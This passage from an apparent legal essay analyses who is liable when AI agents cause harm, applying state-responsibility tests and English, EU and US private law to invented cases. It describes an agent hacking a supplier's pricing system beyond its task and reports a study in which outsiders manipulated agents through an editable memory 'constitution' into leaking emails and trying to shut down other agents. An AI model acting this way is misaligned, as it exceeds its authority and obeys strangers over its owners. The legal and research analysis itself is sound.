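- A company that contributes to harm by others should stop contributing, use its influence to reduce whatever harm remains, and help to put right its share.
- A company that has not contributed, but whose products or services are directly linked to the harm through a business relationship, should use its influence to prevent or reduce it. The Principles do not expect it to pay for a remedy, though it may choose to.

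In the invoice case, the building firm probably caused the harm, since its agent sent the accusation in its name. The rental company arguably contributed by giving the agent unrestricted access to email. The laboratory might be linked to the harm only through its customer, but that could change if it learned about the flaw and did nothing. The UN human rights office gave similar advice about banks in 2017, saying that a bank linked to a client's abuses could come to be seen as contributing to them if it knew of the problem and failed over time to take reasonable steps.

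The European Union's AI Act imposes binding duties. Since August 2025, providers of general-purpose models (roughly, the developers) have had to keep technical documentation and give the companies that build on their models enough information to understand their capabilities and limits. Models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply, and many openly released models are exempt from these two duties. Providers of the most capable models must also test them, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these rules with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

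The duty to inform other companies is the most useful one in the invoice case. A laboratory might well have breached that duty if it knew its model confused people who share a name and left this out of its documentation. The duty to reduce systemic risks is less likely to help, because such risks must have a significant impact on the European market and be able to spread widely. One mistaken email does not qualify, though a flaw behind thousands of them might. The Act itself gives the woman no right to damages, so she would have to rely on another law, such as negligence.

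### Three companies and one email

None of these courts considered a company's duty to a private person, so their reasoning applies to the invoice case only by analogy. Suppose the builder rents the agent from a company that connected it to email. Before release, the laboratory's tests showed that the model sometimes combines information about two people who share a name. Over the past month, three people have complained to the rental company about messages meant for somebody else. On Tuesday, a customer phones the builder to say that the agent has written to his brother by mistake, and on Thursday the agent writes to the woman's employer.

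| Party | What it could foresee | What it could do | What would count as failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The laboratory (developer) | The model will sometimes attach one person's details to another | Repair the model, warn customers and investigate reports of errors | Releasing the model without mentioning the flaw, or ignoring repeated reports |
| The rental company (deployer and integrator) | An agent with unrestricted email will contact the wrong people | Limit the agent to approved addresses, or require approval before it writes to a new one | Leaving email unrestricted after three complaints |
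| The builder (user) | After Tuesday's call, the agent may write to other strangers | Check the next messages, supply a list of addresses or stop the agent | Letting the agent continue as before |

All three could be at fault, and the facts that matter are mostly about timing. Without Tuesday's call, the case against the builder is much weaker because he had no test results and no other complaints. It is weaker still if the rental company advertised the agent as safe to leave alone. With the call, his position is rather like Albania's, because he had two days to act and could have stopped the agent in a minute.

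The rental company has the least excuse. It knew about actual mistakes, controlled the email connection, and could have prevented the harm with a simple restriction. Its failure is also the easiest to connect to the woman's loss.

The laboratory's position depends more on what it could lawfully and practically do. The ICJ considered legal limits when it assessed a state's influence, and privacy law may prevent a laboratory from reading its customers' emails. That would excuse it for not noticing this message, but not for keeping quiet about the test results, because it could have warned the rental company without reading anyone's emails.

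The precedents do not settle how these parties should divide the cost. ITLOS held that several states sponsoring the same mining company would normally be jointly liable, so a claimant could recover everything from any one of them. It held that a sponsor and the mining company, by contrast, each answer separately for their own failures. The laboratory, the rental company and the builder have different duties, which makes them more like a sponsor and a mining company than like several sponsors. But their failures all led to the same loss, which is a reason to let the woman recover all of it from any one of them.

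### Is reasonable care an empty standard?

"Reasonable steps" may seem to mean very little until an industry has established practices that a court can compare them with. Sailors had been warning each other about hazards for centuries before *Corfu Channel*, whereas companies have been selling AI agents for only a few years, and the products change within months. ITLOS admitted that due diligence is difficult to describe precisely and declined to advise governments on exactly which measures to take. A company accused of carelessness could call almost any precautions reasonable, and it would have expert witnesses to support it.

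The objection is weakest when a company has done nothing. Albania attempted nothing in almost two hours, and Serbia could not point to any initiative. Neither lost because its precautions fell slightly below an accepted standard. A court could similarly conclude that a rental company should have responded somehow to three complaints about the same fault, even without a settled industry practice. A company's own test results can also provide a standard, because they show which danger it knew about and when.

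It has more force when a company did something and the dispute is about whether it did enough. Suppose the laboratory tested the model on 10,000 searches, found the flaw in twenty and reduced that to five before release. Nobody can say with much confidence whether a reasonable laboratory would have gone further. ITLOS said that a sponsor's choice of measures must be reasonable and not arbitrary, but that test would exclude only the worst choices here. The uncertainty is also unfair in practice, because the woman would have to prove what a careful laboratory does, and most of the people who know work for laboratories.

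Written standards can give regulators something more definite to apply than "reasonable". In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice for general-purpose models, which signatories can use to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security describes how to assess and reduce systemic risks. But the code is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign it. It also concentrates on large-scale dangers, so it offers little guidance on how an agent should check a debtor's identity. If companies have too much influence over such standards, due diligence may come to require only what they already do.

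The seabed opinion suggests another solution. Besides the general duty of care, ITLOS identified "direct obligations" that a sponsoring state must meet, such as carrying out environmental impact assessments. A state that breaches one cannot escape liability by showing that it took appropriate measures to make the mining company comply. A legislature could do the same for AI agents, for example by requiring a person's approval before an agent first writes to anyone outside the user's contacts. The rental company would then be at fault for omitting that step, however good its other precautions were. Legislators would have to revise such requirements as agents changed, and would still need the general duty for dangers they had not anticipated.

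## The case that ordinary private law is enough

If the woman in the invoice case sued, it would be in a national court under national law. Some lawyers think that court would not need the law of state responsibility. Domestic judges already decide when an employer answers for a clerk's actions and when a manufacturer pays for harm caused by a faulty machine, and they have far more cases to work from than the International Court of Justice.

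The most thorough defence of this view comes from the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of lawyers and academics under the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos. In July 2026 it issued a legal statement on liability for harm that AI causes without anyone intending it. According to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), the Taskforce concluded that English law can generally deal with such harm and needs no separate regime for AI. Whittaker (2026), in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, explains that the statement describes current law and proposes no reforms. The statement leaves out data protection and the formation of contracts by AI. It does not bind the courts, and few cases about AI have reached them, so it is partly a prediction of what judges will do.

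### Agents, authority and bargains

In agency law, an agent is a person who acts for somebody else, the principal, and the agent's authority determines which acts bind the principal. Actual authority is what the principal gave the agent, in words or by implication from the task. Apparent authority is what the principal led an outsider to believe the agent had. An act within the scope of either binds the principal, and an act outside both does so only if the principal later ratifies it.

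Suppose the builder's AI agent offers a customer 10% off for paying at once. If the builder told it to settle customers' debts on sensible terms, the discount is probably within its actual authority. If he said nothing about terms, it may not be. Even then, a court would probably hold him to the discount, because the customer saw only an offer from the firm's accounts address, and the builder created that appearance by connecting the agent to the address. A customer who talked the agent into cancelling the whole debt would have a much weaker case, because he could hardly have believed that the firm had authorised it.

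Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II* applies the same reasoning to consumers' agents. A consumer's obligations will probably depend on how much authority they delegated, what their use of the agent led others to believe, and what confirmations the software required. The firm considers it unsettled whether a consumer has agreed to terms that only the agent encountered.

Courts have some experience with software that makes bargains unsupervised. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a failure in a trading platform's systems led automated programs to trade at about 250 times the market price. Singapore's Court of Appeal had to decide whether a mistake made the contracts invalid. That depended on what someone knew, and the majority looked to the programmer's state of mind when he wrote the program. As Solicitors Journal points out, that software was deterministic, meaning the same input always produced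 the same output. The programmer of such a system can predict fairly well what it will do, but the developers of a modern model don't write down its decisions in advance.

There is also a formal obstacle, because in law an agent is normally a person who has agreed to act for another. Gervais and Nay, in *The Phantom Agent*, propose treating AI systems as "non-personal agents", whose conduct the law would attribute to identifiable human principals. They argue that the law has never needed to look inside a mind to find intention. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a man who had signed a contract to sell his farm said he had been joking, but an American court held him to the sale because his words and conduct had seemed serious. Courts also convict companies, which have no minds. American statutes on electronic contracts already recognise agreements that software makes without human review, and Gervais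 and Nay find the necessary intention in the decision to deploy it.

Gervais and Nay also ran two experiments. They report evidence from one that AI agents keep pursuing a goal through a series of failures, and from the other that agents devise negotiating strategies nobody programmed. An agent's conduct can therefore end up far from the first instruction, but they do not conclude that the agent should be a legal person. They think attributing the agent's conduct to a principal achieves what supporters of legal personality want, without giving software rights or moral standing.

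Their argument is most convincing for contracts, where the law protects people who reasonably relied on what they were told. The woman in the invoice case relied on nothing and had no agreement with anyone. The rules on authority mainly determine who must keep a promise, but she needs a rule on who must compensate a stranger for an injury.

### Vicarious liability without a wrongdoer

If a human clerk at the building firm had carelessly injured someone while collecting debts, the victim could have relied on vicarious liability. She would have had to show that the clerk was the firm's employee, or in a similar position, and that he committed a tort closely connected with his work.

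The Taskforce concluded that vicarious liability does not extend to an AI agent. Mandagere (2026) explains the reasoning in *You could be liable for not using AI*. The doctrine requires that someone else committed a tort, and an AI system is not a person. A firm can still be vicariously liable if a human employee uses the agent carelessly, but if no employee did, there is no tort to attribute to the firm.

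American writers are more willing to extend the doctrine. *Insuring emerging risks* (2025), from the Institute for Law & AI, suggests that courts could plausibly apply it to AI agents that act for their designers or users. Gervais and Nay go further and list it among the doctrines that already apply to such agents. The English view seems the better account of existing law, because an employer's liability under the doctrine depends on a wrong committed by another person. A judge could ask whether the agent's conduct would have been a tort if a person had done it. But that would be a new rule, so it cannot show that the existing ones are enough.

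Without such an extension, firms have something close to the incentive Schneier warned about, although they could still be liable for their own carelessness.

English law closes part of this gap with non-delegable duties, which a person cannot discharge simply by giving the work to someone else. In the Taskforce's example, an NHS trust, a public body that runs hospitals, buys a diagnostic tool from a developer. If a fault in the tool harms a patient, the trust cannot escape liability by blaming the developer. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* adds that the trust could be liable even if it took all reasonable steps, and would then have to seek a contribution from the developer.

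These duties are rare, however. *New tech, old law* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) mentions prisons, care homes and schools as places where they may arise. In each, the victim is in the defendant's care, as a patient is in a hospital's. The woman was never in the builder's care, so this exception would not help her.

### Negligence, step by step

Negligence is the remaining route for most accidents between strangers. Lawfare lists its usual elements in American law as duty, breach, factual and proximate cause, and injury. English lawyers divide the elements slightly differently, but a claimant in either country must show that the defendant owed her a duty of care, fell below the required standard, and so caused a foreseeable kind of loss.

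The Taskforce expects the duty to depend heavily on a company's place in the supply chain. A careless user will probably be liable for foreseeable harm, and so will the developer of a narrow application. A company that sells software for reading medical scans, for example, may owe patients a duty if it should know that radiologists will struggle to notice the software's errors. The developer of a general-purpose model is unlikely to be liable for uses that were unforeseeable or that others had not tested properly, because customers can use such a model in so many ways.

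A&O Shearman is surprised by the suggestion that an application developer may be more likely to owe a duty if it has issued updates to reduce risks. A company might then think it safer not to issue them. The law firm doubts that many would act on this, since failing to fix a known danger could itself be a breach and would make claims more likely.

The type of loss matters too. English courts readily award damages for injuries and property damage caused by carelessness, but seldom for purely financial loss unless the defendant assumed some responsibility towards the claimant. The woman lost her wages, and the builder had never heard of her, so even clear evidence of carelessness might not be enough to win her damages.

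She would do better to sue for defamation, because the email made a false accusation about her to her employer, and defamation generally does not depend on carelessness. Whittaker reports the Taskforce's view that companies using AI to publish material in the course of business will most likely be liable as commercial publishers. Several common defences will be unavailable if no human reviewed the statement. The laboratory is a less obvious defendant, but Bishop and Richards-Gaskin note that even a model developer might count as a publisher if it had enough practical ability to prevent further publication. This illustrates the case for ordinary private law, because the woman may have a claim without any test of control, provided she chooses the right tort.

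If the agent had instead caused an injury, the next dispute would be about the standard of care. According to Mandagere, courts will probably look at industry guidance, how the model was chosen and tested, and whether it was reasonable to use AI at all. If a system learned its behaviour from data, there is no line of code to criticise, so courts may examine its training data and how its makers tested the results.

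### What must a company foresee?

The Taskforce thinks it "highly likely" that a developer or deployer would be liable for harm from an AI acting autonomously, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* reports that much will also depend on how autonomous the system is and how closely someone supervised it, or should have.

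The words "of the kind" matter because no one could have predicted an email to this woman's employer about this debt, but it is easy to predict that an agent with unrestricted access to email will sometimes contact the wrong person. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) cites the legal scholar Andrew Selbst's argument that many AI errors are unforeseeable unless people can understand how the system works. That is true of individual errors, but a company can know that a model confuses people's names without knowing why.

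Oxford Law Blogs (2024) argues that there is no evidence that tort law will cope worse with AI than with earlier technologies. The post separates failures of capability from misalignment, in which an AI has goals different from those people gave it. The invoice agent pursued the builder's goal but identified the wrong woman. This was a failure of capability, which a company can often measure before release. Misalignment is harder for the Taskforce's approach to handle, because a company may know that models sometimes pursue unintended goals without knowing what form this will take in its own product. If that general knowledge is enough to make a harm foreseeable, almost any autonomous act is foreseeable, but if the law requires more specific knowledge, the least predictable systems will be the hardest to sue over.

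A company might also argue that the agent's own decision broke the chain of causation between its carelessness and the harm. If a criminal deliberately misuses an AI system, the Taskforce says the developer is usually no more liable than a knife manufacturer is for a stabbing. The developer might be liable if the system was obviously dangerous and lacked suitable safeguards, but the Taskforce expects such cases to be rare. When the AI itself does something unexpected, the Taskforce compares it to a child. A child's deliberate act usually does not relieve a careless adult of responsibility, and an agent's choice should not relieve the company that released it. The comparison is sensible, although the company, unlike the adult, has sold the agent to thousands of customers.

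### Proving the cause, and causes that combine

A claimant must normally prove that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's carelessness. That is hard if nobody can show what the agent would have done with better instructions or safeguards. English courts have several ways of dealing with this, and the Taskforce thinks they could apply them to AI.

If evidence is missing because the defendant carelessly failed to keep it, a judge may interpret the claimant's evidence generously and the defendant's critically. Experts may also be able to fill the gap by rerunning the system with different inputs or guardrails. Where scientific evidence cannot establish the cause, the Taskforce points to *Fairchild* (2002). Workers had developed a cancer after several employers exposed them to asbestos, and nobody could prove which exposure had caused the disease. The House of Lords held that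 it was enough for an employer's breach to have materially increased the risk. But A&O Shearman notes that the courts have not applied this approach outside personal injury, so it may not help someone who has lost only money.

A separate principle, material contribution to damage, covers harm that several wrongdoers produce together. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin describe the Taskforce's example of two waste plants, one run by human staff and the other by an AI system. Both carelessly discharge the same amount of waste into a river, together pushing the pollution over a threshold. Neither discharge would have caused the damage alone, but each contributed to it, so a court can hold both operators liable.

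This example is simpler than many that involve AI agents, because both plants broke a duty and their effects add up. Suppose the builder's agent sends a routine query to a credit company's agent, which misreads it and marks the woman as a debtor. The builder's agent treats the mark as confirmation and emails her employer. Each system might have worked properly if paired with a different one, and perhaps neither operator was careless. Material contribution helps a claimant who can prove several breaches of duty, but it does not remove the need to prove a breach.

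The Taskforce did not resolve that problem. According to A&O Shearman, it acknowledged that systems of several agents can behave unpredictably, and that at higher levels of autonomy courts may struggle to hold AI providers liable unless tort law develops further. Srinivasan (2026) objects that much of the debate still assumes a simple chain from developer to deployer to user. She wants legislators to require systems that make agents' actions traceable before courts have to improvise in response to the first serious harms.

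### Defects without fault

Product liability avoids some of these questions because it concerns the condition of the product, not the care its maker took. In American law, a manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, such as a cracked bottle, and the manufacturer is liable even if its quality control was excellent. A design defect affects every copy, and the claimant usually has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have been safer, which is a test close to negligence.

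A flaw in an AI model does not fit neatly into either category. Every copy of the model has it, which suggests a design defect, but nobody designed that particular flaw. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, proposes classifying inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. Under this proposal, if the laboratory trained its model on records that wrongly merged people with the same name, the woman's lawyers would not have to debate how a reasonable laboratory would have designed the model.

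Herbosch thinks tort law needs refinement, not an overhaul, to deal with AI agents. He compares the difficulty of proving causation to medical negligence cases, in which no one can be sure that a patient would have recovered with better treatment, and he finds that AI mostly resembles traditional products. He thinks the real difficulties come from very complex systems and from systems that mostly benefit people other than those who pay for them. He limits his argument to AI that performs specific tasks and treats more general systems as hypothetical, so his conclusion is less secure for the general-purpose agents that companies now sell.

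Britain's strict liability statute, the Consumer Protection Act 1987, would not cover the invoice agent. The Taskforce thinks the Act applies to AI in a physical product such as a robot or a car, but probably not to software alone. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, is reviewing that limit.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive counts software as a product, including AI systems, whether or not it comes inside a machine. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Member states must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it will apply to products that companies place on the market after that date.

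The Directive also has its own definition of control. A product is within the manufacturer's control when the manufacturer adds a component, supplies an update or modifies the product, or when it authorises or consents to someone else doing so. The product also remains within the manufacturer's control as long as the manufacturer can supply updates, even if it never does.

This definition determines how long the manufacturer is responsible for the product's condition. Normally a manufacturer can defend itself by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it put the product on the market. It loses that defence if the defect comes from software within its control, including a bad update or the lack of an update needed for safety. A laboratory that hosts its model and can revise it at any time could not defend itself by showing that the model was safe at release. The company that assembled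 the agent can be liable as the manufacturer of the whole, and the laboratory as the manufacturer of a defective component. The victim can recover full compensation from either.

Two sets of rules make the case easier to prove. A claimant who presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible can ask the court to order disclosure of relevant evidence that the company holds. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and protect trade secrets. It must also presume certain facts unless the company disproves them:

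- It presumes a defect if the company fails to disclose the evidence, if the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction in foreseeable use caused the harm.
- It presumes that the defect caused the damage if the product was defective and the damage is of a kind typical of that defect.
- It presumes either or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, and the claimant shows that the fact is likely.

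These rules could be very useful against a company whose model outsiders cannot inspect, but they would not help the woman. The Directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of personal data, but not the loss of a job. She could claim the cost of restoring her family photographs if the agent had erased them. If the accusation had made her clinically ill, she could claim for the illness and the earnings she lost because of it, but not for the dismissal alone.

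A separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive of 2022, would have made fault and causation easier to prove in ordinary negligence claims about AI. The European Commission withdrew it, so those claims still depend on each country's rules of evidence. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviews Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps left by the withdrawal and reports renewed calls for legislation.

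### Banks, strangers and model developers

The Taskforce expects companies in a supply chain to allocate liability among themselves mainly by contract. The rental company might promise to compensate the builder for faulty messages, and the laboratory might limit what it owes the rental company. These contracts may decide which company bears the final cost, but the woman signed none of them, and they give her no claim against any of the companies. A&O Shearman describes application developers as a "squeezed middle", liable to those below them and often unable to recover the money from the model developers above.

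Regulators face a similar problem when a bank or another supervised company uses an AI agent. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority, for example, has told bank directors that they remain accountable for all AI-driven decisions. This gives a regulator someone to hold to account, but Reed and colleagues doubt that such a rule is enough on its own. Regulation depends on the company knowing its risks and being able to control them. A company that uses an agent loses some of that control, and much of the knowledge about the agent's weaknesses stays with the developer, perhaps as a commercial secret. Some risks appear only when components from different suppliers interact. Reed and colleagues would keep the bank primarily responsible but also regulate its suppliers, according to what each contributed, knew and could have prevented. Their paper is about regulation, not damages, but a court in a negligence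 case would ask about many of the same facts.

Negligence, like due diligence, gives the victim no remedy when everyone was careful. In the Taskforce's words, the risk of harm then "lies where it falls". Matthew Lavy, who led the drafting of the Taskforce's statement, told the Law Gazette that harm can follow even from a reasonable decision to use AI, and that strict liability does not cover pure software. He treats the difficulty of proving causation as more theoretical than real. He may be right, but better evidence would not help a victim when nobody was at fault.

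Singapore's government has also asked who should bear the loss when an agent departs from its instructions despite safeguards. Its digital authority, the IMDA (2026), published a discussion paper on the question in May 2026. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *IMDA issues discussion paper on legal responsibility for AI agents* (2026) notes that the paper covers civil liability and makes no specific recommendations. Like the Taskforce, the lawyers the IMDA consulted thought that contract and negligence could deal with many cases but would need some adaptation. They also discussed strict liability, by analogy with dangerous activities. According to Solicitors Journal, supporters of strict liability value the certainty of compensation, while critics worry that it would discourage companies from using agents and treat careful companies the same as careless ones. In November, Singapore's agencies warned that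 people who use personal AI agents may be liable for what the agents do, depending on the circumstances, according to EconoTimes' *Singapore Advisory Flags Legal Risks as Personal AI Agents Act* (2026).

Model developers have the best chance of escaping liability. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, argues that essential gaps in liability remain, especially for developers. In its statement, the Taskforce partly supports her, since it expects developers of general-purpose models to avoid liability for unforeseeable uses. Ramakrishnan, in the Yale Journal on Regulation, gives a qualified defence of negligence as a way of governing such developers while regulation remains weak. Negligence does cover a laboratory that knew of a specific flaw and concealed it. Chasing debts is also an entirely foreseeable use of an AI agent, so the laboratory in the invoice case could not easily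 claim that it was unexpected. The laboratory would be much less likely to be liable if its tests had not revealed the flaw.

American politicians are relying on private law despite these doubts. In *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that the White House prefers lawsuits to new safety rules, while experts question whether American law covers agents that go rogue. In *They can book trips and manage work projects*, Chesterman (2026) similarly thinks that the law can handle many of the mistakes agents make but that loss of control is harder. Some of the recent incidents happened while companies were testing their models. The European Directive would not apply to a system its maker had neither sold nor put into service, so a victim would probably have to prove negligence.

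### What would the tests for states add?

No source compares these doctrines with the tests for states one by one, so the comparison in the table is an analogy.

| Private law rule | Closest test for states | What the test for states would add |
|---|---|---|
| Authority and ratification | Instructions, and later adoption of an act | Very little; apparent authority already binds principals who gave no instruction |
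| Vicarious liability | Attribution of an organ's conduct | The act counts as the principal's even if the one who did it committed no wrong of its own |
| Negligence | Due diligence | A duty to use influence over others, though compensation is no easier to obtain |
| Product liability | Overall control | Responsibility for harm without a defect |

Overall control would add the most liability but has the weakest justification. It would make a laboratory answer for a user's harassment campaign even if the model worked as it should. The Directive is more lenient because it requires a defect, but stricter because the power to issue updates is enough for control, whereas under *Nicaragua* a state must have used its power.

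Due diligence and negligence are very similar, and English law may favour victims more. A claimant in England can sometimes succeed by showing that the defendant materially contributed to the harm, whereas Bosnia's claim for compensation failed because causation was not proved. But English law seldom requires anyone to protect a stranger from a third party, unless they created the danger or took on responsibility for it. Serbia's duty to prevent the killings came from a treaty and grew with its influence over the killers. A legislature could use that idea to make a laboratory intervene when it learns that a customer's agent is causing harm, even if the laboratory's model has no flaw.

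The rule for organs offers the clearest improvement, because it fills the gap in vicarious liability. If a court treated the builder's agent as international law treats a soldier, no human wrongdoer would be needed. In negligence, the judge would still need a standard of care. The judge could hold the firm liable if a reasonable clerk would have checked the name before writing and the agent did not.

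Domestic lawyers can reach that rule without citing the Articles on State Responsibility. The Munich court did something similar under German law in the case about Google's AI overviews. But outside defamation and contract, English law does not yet seem to have such a rule for AI agents, and the Taskforce's conclusion on vicarious liability makes it harder for a judge to create one.

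## Who has control when several firms make one agent

The five positions first differ on who controls an agent when several firms have each supplied part of it. The judges in *Nicaragua* and *Tadić* considered a simpler relationship, between one government and the forces it supported. In a commercial supply chain, the firm that decides what an agent should do may be unable to change how the agent does it.

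### Three firms and a purchasing agent

The following case is invented. A developer trains a language model and hosts it on its own servers. An integrator uses the model to build a purchasing agent, adding a web browser, a tool for running code and customers' logins for their suppliers' websites. A furniture retailer deploys the agent. On a Friday afternoon, an employee in the retailer's purchasing department tells the agent to buy 2,000 garden chairs at the lowest price it can get, and then goes home.

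The agent finds a flaw in a supplier's ordering site that nobody at the supplier knew about. It uses the flaw to enter the supplier's pricing system, where it lowers the price of the chairs for every customer. By Monday the supplier has lost €400,000. Nobody at the three firms told the agent to break in or knew that it had.

The firms control the agent through several separate means. Some of these pass from the developer to the integrator if the developer releases the model's weights and the integrator runs the model itself.

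| Lever | Who holds it if the developer hosts the model | Who holds it if the integrator runs released weights |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Developer | Developer until release, then anyone with a copy |
| Hosting | Developer | Integrator |
| Tools | Integrator | Integrator |
| Permissions | Integrator sets the maximum, retailer chooses within it | The same |
| Standing instructions | Integrator writes most of them, retailer adds its purchasing rules | The same |
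| Task | Employee, on the retailer's behalf | The same |
| Monitoring | Retailer and integrator see the agent's actions, developer sees the requests to its model | Retailer and integrator |
| Stop switch | All three firms | Retailer and integrator |

The integrator could have prevented the break-in most directly, by stopping the agent from running its own code against other companies' websites. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, a paper mainly about American law, describe a theory that places liability on whoever can avoid an accident most cheaply. They point out that users may be unable to tell whether an agent is defective, or to change it even if they can tell. Under that theory, the integrator is a better defendant than the retailer. The tests of attribution depend instead on a principal's relationship with the wrongdoer.

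### Applying the tests

Effective control has to cover the particular operation, here the break-in to the pricing system, and on the strict reading it has to do so from beginning to end. The employee set the agent to work, the integrator's tools and the developer's training influenced its methods, and any of the firms could have stopped it. None of them could do all of this, and none used the power it had over the break-in, so the supplier could not attribute the act to anyone under this test.

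*Treaty-Following AI* supports a looser reading of effective control, under which the power to order a stop may be enough, but it assumes that a single state deploys and runs the agent. If three firms can each stop the agent, each would have effective control under this reading, even a developer that has never heard of the retailer. The judgments about militias do not explain whether a court could instead combine the partial control of separate parties.

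Overall control would probably cover the retailer and the integrator, if a court were willing to apply the test to a single agent. The retailer pays for the agent and plans what it buys. The integrator equips it, and if its standing instructions tell the agent to search every supplier's site for discounts, it also helps plan the purchasing in general. The developer supplies the model and the computing but has no part in deciding how anyone buys furniture, so it is more like a state that only sends weapons.

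Under the organ view, only the retailer is responsible, because it put the agent to work on its own purchasing and the agent broke in while doing that work. This is the simplest claim for the supplier to bring, but it leaves out the integrator, which had much more influence over the agent's methods. The retailer would have to rely on its contract to recover anything from the integrator.

Under due diligence, any of the firms could be liable, or none. The developer may have known from its tests that the model exploits security flaws when pursuing a goal, and said nothing. The integrator may have left the code tool unrestricted for convenience. The retailer may have ignored a warning to keep someone on duty while the agent worked. Each lever in the table suggests a precaution, and a firm cannot be at fault for failing to use a lever it did not have. If all three firms took reasonable care,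 the supplier would bear the whole €400,000.

### Owners, outsiders and tool makers

The table assumes that each lever stays with the firm that is supposed to hold it. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence against that assumption. Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks interacting with a small group of agents, often trying to make them misbehave. The agents ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a model to messaging services, a memory and a computer's command line. Each agent had an owner who configured it and could change its permissions, which made the owner both integrator and deployer. "Non-owners" could talk to the agents but had no authority over them.

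The agents often obeyed the non-owners anyway. One gave a researcher who was not its owner a list of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with him. In another test, a non-owner persuaded an agent to adopt an online "constitution" and keep a link to it in its memory. The non-owner could still edit the document, and added rules that got the agent to try to shut down other agents and to remove people from a chat server. The non-owner was therefore writing some of the standing instructions that the owner was supposed to control.

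If something similar had happened to the purchasing agent, a court applying the effective control test might find that the stranger had instructed or directed the break-in, which would make the act the stranger's. The retailer could still be responsible on the organ view, since the agent was working in the retailer's name, or under due diligence if someone had carelessly left the instructions open to outsiders.

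The owners did have power over their agents when they used it. One researcher pressed an agent to leave a chat server, and the agent agreed to go. It had been promising to leave for more than an hour when its owner told the agent that the server was its own, and it immediately said it would stay. As with American aid to the Contras, having the power to intervene did not mean that anyone was exercising control.

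The company hosting a model can also interrupt an agent against its owner's wishes. Four of the agents ran on Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. When Shapira and colleagues asked one of these four about politically sensitive subjects, such as the imprisonment of the Hong Kong publisher Jimmy Lai, its answers repeatedly broke off with an "unknown error", which the researchers attributed to the provider. If they were right, hosting gives a developer some control over particular tasks, though interrupting an answer involves far less control than directing a break-in.

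Responsibility was hardest to assign when an agent lacked a suitable tool. A non-owner asked an agent to delete an email containing a secret, but the agent had no way to delete single messages. With the non-owner's approval, it reset its whole email setup. The owner had to reinstall the setup, and the secret was still on the email company's server. Shapira and colleagues ask whether the fault lies with the non-owner, the owner who set no access controls, the makers of the framework, or the model's provider, but they do not decide. They suggest the framework's makers might be at fault for giving the agent unrestricted access to the command line. But elsewhere they list that access among their own choices for the project, which weakens the case against the framework's makers and strengthens the case against whoever configured the agent.

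The researchers wanted to find out whether such failures could happen and did not try to measure how often they do. They also used early software that frequently broke down, and gave the agents wider permissions than a cautious company would.

### When the developer releases the weights

Suppose the developer has published the model's weights, and the integrator runs the model on rented servers. The developer can no longer watch the agent or stop it. It would therefore lack effective control on even the loosest reading of that test, and it already lacked overall control. The integrator now hosts the model and can train it further, which strengthens the case that it has overall control. The result on the organ view doesn't change, because the retailer still deploys the agent.

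The developer's duty of care also changes, because it has to take most of its precautions before release. It can test whether the model breaks into websites, reduce that tendency and document what remains. If it discovers the problem later, it can publish a warning and a corrected version, but it cannot make the integrator act on either. The International Court of Justice linked Serbia's duty to its influence, and by that reasoning a developer without influence owes little after release. A court could still find that the developer was careless to release the model knowing it could not correct mistakes.

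If the integrator trains the released model to bargain harder and this also makes it more likely to break rules, the original developer has a good defense against the supplier's claim. The integrator made the change and was the only firm that could have tested the result.

### A helper from another firm

In another version of the case, the retailer's agent stays within the ordering site. It finds a negotiating agent another company offers online, asks it to get a better price, and pays its fee. The negotiating agent then breaks into the pricing system. Nobody at the retailer chose the negotiating agent or knew it existed.

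The retailer plainly lacked effective control on the strict reading. Even if its own agent had told the helper to use the flaw, a court would have to attribute that instruction to the retailer before it could attribute the break-in. The overall control test suggests that the negotiating company had control, because it equips the helper and decides how it generally works, whereas the retailer's agent gave the helper one job. A court might still attribute the break-in to the retailer by analogy with the private detective in *Tadić*, because the retailer could have entrusted a specific task to the helper through its own agent.

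On the organ view, the helper is the negotiating company's instrument. Under Article 6 of the Articles on State Responsibility, when one state places an organ at another's disposal, the organ's conduct counts as the borrowing state's while it exercises that state's governmental authority. The International Law Commission had in mind an organ working under the borrower's exclusive direction and control, such as a team of doctors sent to help in an epidemic. A negotiating agent that serves thousands of customers on its owner's terms does not resemble such an organ, so the retailer would probably not answer for it.

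Gabison and Xian suggest how American negligence law might apply. A principal that carelessly chooses an agent may be liable for negligent selection. When the agent itself chooses other agents, they think a claim for negligent supervision is more likely. The retailer would then be at fault for letting its agent hire helpers without a list of approved ones or any check on what they did. How much supervision is reasonable depends on the risk. They expect more supervision of an agent that designs a public library and orders the materials than of one that books a holiday.

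They also warn that a principal has less control over agents further down a hierarchy, and that holding only the parties behind the coordinating agent liable gives nobody a reason to improve the other agents. If the retailer alone paid for the break-in, the negotiating company would have little incentive to repair its product. Instructions can also spread between agents. In *Agents of Chaos*, the agent with the compromised constitution passed the link to another agent without anyone asking it to.

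### Several parties to one wrong

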